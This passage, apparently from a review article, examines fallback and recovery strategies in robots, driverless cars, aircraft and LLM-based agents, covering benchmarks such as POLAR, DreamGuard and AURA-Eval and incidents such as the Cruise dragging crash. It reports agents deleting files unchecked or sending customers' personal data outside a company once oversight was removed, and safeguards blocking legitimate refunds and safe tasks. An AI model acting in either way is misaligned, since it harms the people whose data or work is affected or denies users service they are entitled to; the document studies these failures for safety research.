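3. Plan again with a larger set of possible actions.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control.

The robot is supposed to try these in order until one succeeds, but Zhong and colleagues also assume that stopping always works. Presumably the last three are for getting the robot moving again, since it would otherwise never reach them.

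They tested different parts of the design on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 600 attempts per version.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

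If the original controller did not start a random half of its tasks, its collision rate would fall from 18% to 9%, the same as with ranking, but only because it was attempting half as many tasks. A fallback rate of 50% would reveal this.

The fallback rate is not enough by itself either. The two versions with a shield but no ranking used fallbacks about equally often, in 11% and 12% of attempts, but the one that chose at random succeeded far less and got stuck more. Collisions per completed task are also useful. The random version had fewer collisions in total than ranking alone, but more for every 100 successes, with 23 compared with 15, while the version with both ranking and a shield had 5.

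Zhong and colleagues, who work for a company that develops control technology, recommend reporting a separate rate for each fallback, because a brief stop is much less disruptive than a call for help. However, they publish only the total. Separate rates would have helped explain why people intervened in 12% of attempts with the full design when the robot used fallbacks in only 8%. They have not tested the full design on a real robot. It succeeded 3 percentage points more often than ranking alone, but they acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance.

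Their figures for the risk estimate are unreliable. They compare methods at a setting that should detect 90% of collisions, so each method should miss about 10%, but the reported miss rates range from 14% to 88%. The collision rates in the table do not depend on these figures.

### When a robot asks too often

A robot may also fall back on asking a person when it does not need to. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) measured this in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, using 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated flat. Before planning, a language model scores each instruction for ambiguity, references to things that do not exist, and contradictions with the map. Fixed rules then decide whether the robot carries out the instruction, asks for clarification or refuses. The scores cover misunderstandings but not how much harm an action could do.

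With this check, the robot asked about 88% of the ambiguous instructions, compared with 59% for a similar planner without it. But the share of multi-step instructions it planned correctly fell from 66% to 43%. Sobczak and colleagues attribute this drop to caution, which explains only part of it. Of the 61 multi-step instructions, the robot declined to carry out 17 with the check and 13 without it. Among those it carried out, correct plans fell from 40 out of 48 to 26 out of 44, so the planner itself also did worse. The cause is unclear from the results.

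Overall, the check only slightly increased the share of instructions for which the robot correctly chose to act, ask or refuse, from 82% to 84%. A simpler planner without the check chose correctly for 85%. These totals depend on the mix of instructions, and more than half of those in this benchmark should not be carried out as given. Unnecessary questions would lower the total much more in a home where nearly every instruction is clear.

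### Collisions too rare to simulate by chance

The car in Hartsell and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so 608 runs were enough to test the risk estimate. If a car collided once in 1,000 hours, the same number of one-minute runs would probably produce no collisions. Certifying a very low rate takes a very large number of harmless runs, or of harmless past calls when the evidence is an agent's log.

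A simulator can complete many runs, but the result depends on how often it generates the rare combinations of events that cause accidents. Hartsell and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conditions more often than they would occur by chance. This produces more collisions to study, but researchers then have to weight each one by how often its conditions occur on real roads, which they have to learn from records of real driving. If a sensor fault in heavy rain is ten times as common as they assume, the collisions it causes will be ten times as common as they estimate.

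## Benchmark experiments with language-model agents

A software agent acts through tool calls, such as booking a flight, changing a customer's record or sending an email. It can reduce the risk of a call in three ways. It can check before the call, as CASEL does when it verifies a call or asks a person for approval. It can prepare to undo the call, for instance by copying the old record. Or it can compensate for a mistake afterwards, for instance with a refund. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with simulated tools.

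### Compensating for a series of actions

A database usually carries out a group of changes completely or not at all. This is impractical when the changes take a long time or involve several companies, because it would have to keep the data locked throughout. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect at once. Every step has a compensating action C that reverses its result. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order:

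Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) undoes the completed steps of a group of language-model agents when a later step fails. If one agent books a hotel, a second books a train and a third fails to book the flight, SagaLLM cancels the train and the hotel. It keeps its own record of the bookings and how they depend on each other, because a language model may forget early steps in a long conversation.

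STRATUS uses a similar method to repair cloud computing services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it groups repairs into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken. STRATUS keeps or reverses a transaction's changes based on a number that measures the severity of the problem. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likens this rule to a rollback mechanism. The rule can only catch harm that the severity number reflects.

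### Why a refund does not restore the earlier state

Chang and Geng promise that a failed job ends in "a coherently compensated return to the original state", but compensation often doesn't fully restore that state. If a hotel keeps a cancellation fee, cancelling the booking leaves the customer with less money than before. If an agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, a second email can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient may already have read it.

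Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for true restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The refund fails the second condition if the hotel has to agree to it, and the email fails the third. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether the agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind.

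Restoring the agent itself is easier, but it can cause new harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always return an agent's memory to an earlier point by deleting the later text, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. An agent restored this way may not remember making a payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that prevent such repeats by logging every effect that has reached the outside world. The log doesn't reverse those effects, so someone still has to deal with them.

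### How POLAR scores a tool call

SagaLLM and STRATUS use their undo steps after something has gone wrong. POLAR, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches for an undo sequence before a tool call and blocks the call if it finds no good enough sequence. It relies on a hand-written catalogue that assigns each state-changing tool to one of five classes.

| Class | What the catalogue states | Score |
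|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| 2 | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| 4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| 5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

The weight w, which is at most 1, expresses how confident the catalogue's author is in the entry. The loss, from 0 up to but not including 1, stands for costs such as a cancellation fee. The search works as follows:

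1. POLAR reads the current state of the bookings or accounts from the database.
2. It starts with the agent's most recent proposed call and works backwards, looking up the ways to undo each one.
3. If a call has no usable entry, or only entries in classes 4 and 5, POLAR blocks the proposal.
4. Otherwise it combines the undo steps into complete sequences and gives each sequence the score of its weakest step.
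5. It approves the proposal if at least one sequence scores 0.80 or more. If several do, it records the one with the smallest total loss as the recovery plan.

Suppose a customer wants to add a bag to a reservation and move to a later flight. Adding a bag is in class 2, because the agent can use the same tool to change the baggage back, and class 2 steps scored 0.99 in the experiments. Changing the flight is in class 3, because changing back may mean paying a difference in fare. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 (invented figures), it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The whole sequence then scores

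min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855,

and POLAR approves it. The recovery plan is to change the flight back and then remove the bag. With a loss of 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the proposal. It would also do so if the agent wanted to email the customer a travel certificate as well, since an email scores 0.

Scoring a plan by its lowest-scoring step means that one irreversible action is enough to stop it, but the score ignores costs that add up across steps. Five flight changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, although undoing them could mean paying five fare differences. The score also leaves out whether the customer asked for the change and how much harm it could do before anyone reverses it.

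### Rewards with and without POLAR

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with an airline, a shop or a telecoms provider. The agent earns a reward for handling the task correctly. Each of six models did 150 runs per domain, both with POLAR and without it.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
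|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

With POLAR, the mean reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18, were on airline tasks for the four models that did worst on them without POLAR. These averages exclude runs that crashed. When Kang and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task that finished both with and without POLAR, the four gains were between 0.07 and 0.14, and the smallest could be due to chance.

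The two strongest models earned less reward with POLAR on both airline and retail tasks, possibly because they made fewer mistakes for it to prevent, so more of the calls it blocked were correct. On retail tasks, most of the calls POLAR blocked were for returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are entitled to request.

These rewards don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled the 1,745 calls it blocked as harmful or harmless. An agent can lose reward because POLAR blocked a legitimate refund, and it can gain reward by doing nothing when the correct response is to leave the booking alone. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues restricted the catalogue to class 1, which contains no airline tools, so POLAR blocked nearly every change to a booking. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of experiments. The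 benefit on airline tasks may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from the search for an undo sequence.

### Undo sequences that fail

POLAR never carries out the undo sequences it finds, and it checks their conditions against the state before the call rather than the state the call would produce. It also depends on what the catalogue records. If the catalogue lists a way to cancel a booking but omits the email that the booking triggers, POLAR may approve the booking as reversible.

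Such entries are hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a similar catalogue that rates 536 tools on five levels, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed a sample, largely by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the catalogue, and 67 were more pessimistic. Some of the disagreement was about what to count, such as the possibility that someone outside might have seen the change. The formal test of irreversibility for the lunar robot avoids this question because it depends only on which states the robot can reach.

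Waghmare and Sufi also carried out real undo commands on small test files and databases, and several removed other people's work:

- An agent edited a file, and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits.
- An agent created a database table, and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the row.
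- An agent saved a change in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, and a colleague then saved another. The standard command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the history and left the agent's in place.

A test that compared only the states before and after would have counted the database undo as a complete success. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists the same problem among the open challenges for agents working in parallel, since cancelling one agent's task must not undo another agent's work.

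An undo program can avoid overwriting later work by first checking whether anyone has changed the data since the agent's edit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program that did this left the changed file alone, which preserved both the later work and the agent's mistake. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the file alone when they were on the same line. The tests covered only two to four files or databases per case, and nobody made changes while an undo was in progress, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

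### Recognising a risk without avoiding it

An undo sequence is unnecessary if the agent avoids the mistake in the first place. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Each run became three tests:

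1. In the knowledge test, the model reads a general description of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
2. In the identification test, it reads the actual record of the run and answers the same question.
3. In the execution test, it takes over as the agent just before the risky action. It passes only if another language model gives its next actions the highest safety score.

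The nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time and the identification test 60% to 88% of the time. They passed the execution test only 5% to 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed the execution test 16% of the time, little better than the others.

The gap is probably real but smaller than measured. All 328 actions are risky, so a model that called everything risky would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The execution test also uses only situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so its pass rates are lower than they would be on ordinary tasks.

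Tang and colleagues used the gap to build a safeguard. Before the agent acts, a second copy of the same model judges the proposed action. If it finds a risk, it explains the risk and the agent proposes something else. An earlier step rewrites the situation in general terms, because models recognise risks better in that form. Averaged over eight models, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. The failure rate therefore fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, or by almost two thirds. The "55.3% reduction" in risky actions that Tang and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points.

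Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt achieved much of this improvement without a verifier, raising the average pass rate to 45%. The average helpfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.7 to 1.2 with either method, so the agents did not become safer simply by doing less. However, the verifier accepts a risky call if the agent first gets the user's confirmation, and the helpfulness score doesn't measure how many extra questions users had to answer.

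### DreamGuard

A verifier that judges one action at a time can miss a danger that builds up gradually. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done. Before each action, the network predicts the situation that would follow and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up.

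DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score is above a threshold, and puts it on hold if only the combined score is above its own threshold. Otherwise the action goes ahead. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using runs known to be safe, which controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed dangers. Each decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for guardrails that ask a language model to reason about the action.

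| Benchmark | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift result is the best partly because Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on other runs from that benchmark. The result also seems to rest on only 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones, since all the percentages reported for interrupted runs on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27. With the same thresholds, false alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift.

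In a live test, DreamGuard monitored an agent that used GPT-5.1 on 100 tasks. The share of the 48 unsafe tasks that ended safely rose from 19% to 73%, while the share of the 52 harmless tasks completed fell from 94% to 90%, a difference of two tasks. With the next best guardrail, TS-Guard, three fewer unsafe tasks ended safely and the drop in completed harmless tasks was the same, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Lin and colleagues made DreamGuard very sensitive for this test, with a target false-alarm rate of 60% on safe runs. At a less sensitive setting, fewer unsafe tasks would probably have ended safely.

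DreamGuard supplies the risk estimate that the decision loop needs, but when it interrupts an action, it doesn't suggest a safer one as a contingency.

### Tasks with and without a safe way through

An agent that refuses everything would do well in a test that counted only unsafe actions. To avoid this, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) includes two versions of many tasks. In one version, at least one action does what the user asked while avoiding the danger. In the other, no action does both, so the agent has to ask, suggest something else or refuse.

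The benchmark has 1,249 items, built from 157 records of agents at work. In each item, the model reads an unfinished record and writes the agent's next thought and action. Three AI judges then decide by majority vote whether the action is safe and what kind of response it is.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
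| Other open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do the task. In a sample of 84 items, a panel of five AI judges disagreed with people about safety on roughly one item in five. Errors on this scale make the 5–7% figures doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain the large differences between the two columns.

When a task had no safe version, the leading models most often proposed another way to reach the user's goal, doing so in 27% to 31% of cases. They rarely refused when a safe way existed. Models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models, even when they could have done the task safely.

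Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a task at a time, such as how many people an action would affect or whether anyone would review it first. When they removed the review, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original task became unsafe. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent the same data once the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. Asking a person is among the most common fallbacks for software agents, and these models often had no good substitute when nobody was available to answer.

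The results also qualify Tang and colleagues' finding. Unsafe actions in AURA-Eval most often occurred when the model carried out the request without mentioning the risk in its written reasoning. Leading models that explained the risk generally acted more safely, but Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, still acted unsafely about half the time after explaining it. A verifier can help with both failures, but only if it notices the risk itself, which is less likely when it is a copy of the model that overlooked it.

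### What each study counted

The studies measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Models acting as agents | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A low task reward, with no separate measure of harm | Mostly small models | Lost reward, but not the cost of undoing |
| Tang and colleagues | Any action below the top safety score | Models from 2023 to early 2025 | Helpfulness |
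| Lin and colleagues | An unsafe run that the guardrail did not stop | GPT-5.1, from 2025, in the live test | False alarms, delay and lost usefulness |
| Shang and colleagues | An unsafe next action | 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Unnecessary refusals |
| Waghmare and Sufi | An undo that leaves damage or destroys later work | None in the undo tests | Damage caused by the undo itself |

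Three of the studies measure a probability of failure. None measures expected loss or the average of the worst outcomes, so the results cannot show whether an agent meets a risk limit stated in those terms. All the models in the table have newer successors, which may recognise more of these risks.

Most of the side effects in the table come from blocking or interrupting an agent. When an agent in AURA-Eval proposes an alternative, the test ends without checking whether the alternative works or causes harm of its own. Only Waghmare and Sufi measured the damage caused by recovery actions, and no agent chose those actions. None of these benchmarks includes a task like the record deletion, in which an agent has to notice that the obvious precaution, a backup, could itself leak.

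Such a benchmark would need agents that can undo their actions, and few published designs can. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

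## Records and accidents of systems in service

The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines the minimal risk condition, a driverless car's usual fallback, as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes a car causes less risk if it moves less. That is true of many faults, such as a failing camera, because the car is less likely to hit someone if it stands still. But the assumption doesn't account for vehicles that might run into the stopped car or need to get past it.

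Despite its name, a minimal risk condition under the standard need not minimise risk in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, therefore distinguish it from a safe state, in which the risk is acceptable. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may have had no better option and still pose more risk than is acceptable.

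Tandon and colleagues list eleven incidents from public sources, most of which involve cars or robots that stopped in the wrong place. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle responding to a mass shooting. The car hit nothing, so a safety record that counted only collisions would omit this incident.

### The Cruise accident

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The times and speeds below come from the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

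| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres from where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake from 31 km/h. |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
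| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian only by requesting the brakes at the moment she landed, half a second earlier than it did. The car's camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her two seconds before she landed, when the car had about 23 metres left to stop. A car travelling at 28 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in less than 8 metres. These distances are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not account for a possible collision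 between them.

The first stop was a sensible response to the impact. The dragging happened because the car then tried to reach a place its software treated as safer. Two errors in the software's model of its surroundings made that move appear safe.

The software's main error was misjudging where the pedestrian was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the type of collision determined whether the car stayed where it was or pulled out of traffic. The software classified this collision as a side impact, which would have left the pedestrian beside the car instead of under it. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because the software already responded to any struck object other than a vehicle as though it were a pedestrian.

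The other error was in the map, which had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. After a side impact, the car was supposed to stop in that lane. It was already there, but the software calculated that it still had to move. If the software had been right about either the pedestrian or the lane, the car would probably have stayed still.

A side camera provided evidence against the first error by showing the pedestrian's legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them. The car stopped because of a safeguard for a different problem, a mismatch between its wheel speeds. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

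Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. A calculation with invented figures supports waiting. Suppose waiting half a minute carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing another collision, with a loss of 50, and moving with a person underneath causes an extra loss of 100. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.05, so moving at once is better only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 2,000. A car that has just run over something it cannot identify has no basis for putting the probability that low.

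California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car still. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure did more than the accident to force the shutdown.

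### When a stopped car may move again

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that EU regulation already allows a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only once its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part. These rules might not have helped in San Francisco, because Cruise's software pulled the car over in order to reach a minimal risk condition, so the car was arguably not yet in one.

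The rules also barely cover what to do if the cause remains or the car has only partly recovered. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes, including a hardware fault, sudden ice, a lost radio connection and interference by passengers. A remote operator must identify the cause and decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place to stop. The information usually comes from the car, and the fault that stopped it may also have damaged its sensors. Operators may also have several vehicles to look after and little to do until something suddenly goes wrong. Kröger and Brettin therefore expect them to make mistakes, though fewer as they gain experience.

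Remote help brings a further risk, because the connection can fail while the car depends on it. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site its software can't handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the link drops halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and its software, which was not designed for the site, can't be relied on to stop it safely.

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line whenever the link is lost. In an earlier simulation study, some of the same researchers tested this on an urban road with another vehicle following, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions. The danger is a rear-end collision, which proofs about stopping trajectories often leave out. Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without regard to the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

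One proposal is to allow remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the car to an adequate stop by itself. Engineers would then have to prove that the on-board system works, instead of having to prove that a mobile network is reliable, which is almost impossible. However, the car could no longer use remote help to get through places where the on-board system doesn't work.

### The San Francisco power cut

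Remote help can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

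Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 64, staff or others had to retrieve the car.

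The 96% figure is a poor measure of the harm because it counts a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away as a success. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and Waymo did not say how many such stops its cars make on a normal day, so the number due to the power cut is unknown.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency services, describes some of the consequences. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

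Waymo's hotline for first responders, the second line of help, was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised a city hearing at which Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed its remote staff. Such dependence between contingency actions makes two safeguards less effective together than they seem. The hotline existed for cars that remote staff had not managed to move, and it became slow just when there were many of them.

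Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, and the public evidence is not enough to determine how much the lost connections contributed.

A simple model with invented figures shows how a fleet can get into this state. Suppose 800 cars each drive for ten minutes on average before a dark signal makes them ask for help, and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, which reduces the requests to the 40 a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 stand still, and each waits about ten minutes for an answer.

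With 1,600 cars and the same staff, the number of cars moving would still be only 400, and each wait would last half an hour. On a normal day, when each of the 800 cars might send a request once every two hours, the staff would receive about seven requests a minute and have plenty of time to spare, so the problem would not appear in the ordinary record.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and that the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars ask less often. In the model, halving the rate of requests would be just enough to remove the queue. However, cars will more often cross dark junctions without a person's confirmation. Waymo has not published figures on how often those confirmations prevented a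 mistake, so outsiders cannot judge how much the change reduces safety.

Smaller groups of cars had already made fallback stops at the same time. Tandon and colleagues mention about ten robotaxis that stopped simultaneously in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and could not move off the road. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same event in the same way, so a test showing that one car can stop harmlessly does not establish that a hundred could do so in one neighbourhood.

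### Retries that keep an outage going

Stopped cars can also cause other cars to stop. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis blocked one another. Remote staff may have had to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. If the blocked cars also sent help requests, the backlog would have grown and cars would have blocked others for longer. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

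Computing services have a similar problem, which researchers call a metastable failure. A brief disturbance overloads a service, and the service's own attempts to recover keep it overloaded after the disturbance ends. The usual cause is retrying failed requests, a fallback that looks harmless.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700 (invented figures). If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it abandons that attempt and sends the request again, up to three more times. The servers process all attempts in order of arrival, including the abandoned ones.

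Now the servers stop for ten seconds. The load rises from 700 attempts a second to 1,400, 2,100 and then 2,800, because senders retry each failed request up to three times. By the time the servers restart, 23,800 attempts are waiting. A new attempt has to wait almost 24 seconds, so its sender gives up long before the answer arrives and tries again. The load stays at 2,800 a second and the queue keeps growing. The service is running at full capacity, but every answer comes too late to be useful. The outage continues until someone intervenes, even though users never asked for more than the service could normally handle.

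Without retries, only 7,000 attempts would be waiting after the ten seconds. The servers could clear these in about 23 seconds, because they can handle 300 more a second than arrive. Even one retry per request would overload them, since it would double the load to 1,400 attempts a second.

There are several remedies, and most of them limit the fallback:

- Programs can cap their retries at, say, 10% of normal requests. The load then never exceeds 770 a second, and the service recovers by itself.
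- Programs can wait longer after each failure, by a partly random amount, so that they do not all return at once.
- Servers can discard attempts whose senders have already given up, and spend their capacity on the rest.
- Operators can turn most users away for a while. If they admit one user in five as soon as the servers restart, the load falls to at most 560 a second, and the queue is gone in less than a minute.

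The last remedy resembles Waymo's decision to suspend its service. The load has to fall well below normal for a while, because the retries and the queue remain even after the number of users returns to normal.

Failovers, which move work from a failed server to the others, can spread an outage. Suppose three servers can each handle 500 requests a second, and each receives 400. If one fails, the other two receive 600 each and are overloaded. If that makes a second server fail, the last one receives all 1,200. A safe failover requires spare capacity, so the three servers together should receive no more than 1,000 requests a second, the most that two of them can handle.

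Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give the example of a software agent that finds a computing service running slowly after an update and proposes to undo the update or move traffic elsewhere. They would let the agent act only after policy checks, with a trial on a small part of the system and a rollback ready. These precautions suit a faulty update but are weaker against overload, because moving 1% of the traffic may work well even when moving all of it would bring down the servers that receive it. Their survey finds fairly strong evidence that agents can read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a running system.

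### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

An aircraft cannot stop where it is, so its fallback has to involve motion. In 2014, the US Air Force introduced an automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter jet. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late for this manoeuvre to avoid the ground, the system carries it out and then returns control to the pilot.

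The system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. They put collision avoidance last, although it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept pulling up needlessly. The system therefore waits until a pilot who intended to recover would already have done so, and the pilot can override it. As a result, it may act too late, or not at all, in some cases where an earlier intervention would have prevented a crash.

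The best-known save happened in Arizona in 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground until the system levelled it and pulled it up. The case suits the system's assumptions well because the aircraft was working, the terrain map was accurate, and the unconscious pilot was not trying to do anything that the system could interfere with.

Cruise's software in effect put moving out of traffic before making sure that the move would do no harm. A requirement like the F-16's first one would have kept the car still until the software had established that no one was underneath.

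*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes a system for small drones that NASA researchers have tested and that chooses among several fallbacks. The system runs separately from the drone's autopilot. About once a second it estimates the probability that the drone will lose control, and another program estimates the probability that a crash would seriously injure or kill someone on the ground. A table then maps the two probabilities to a recommendation to continue, to return or land at a prepared site, or to land at once.

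The table is quick and easy to check, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose every loss of control ends in a crash. If the probability of losing control is 0.4 and the probability that a crash would hurt someone is 0.2, the overall probability of a casualty is 0.08, and the drone continues under the table's rules. If the two figures are 0.02 and 0.3, the overall probability is 0.006, but the drone has to land. The drone therefore continues at a risk thirteen times as high as one that makes it land. Multiplying the two estimates and comparing the result with a single limit would avoid this.

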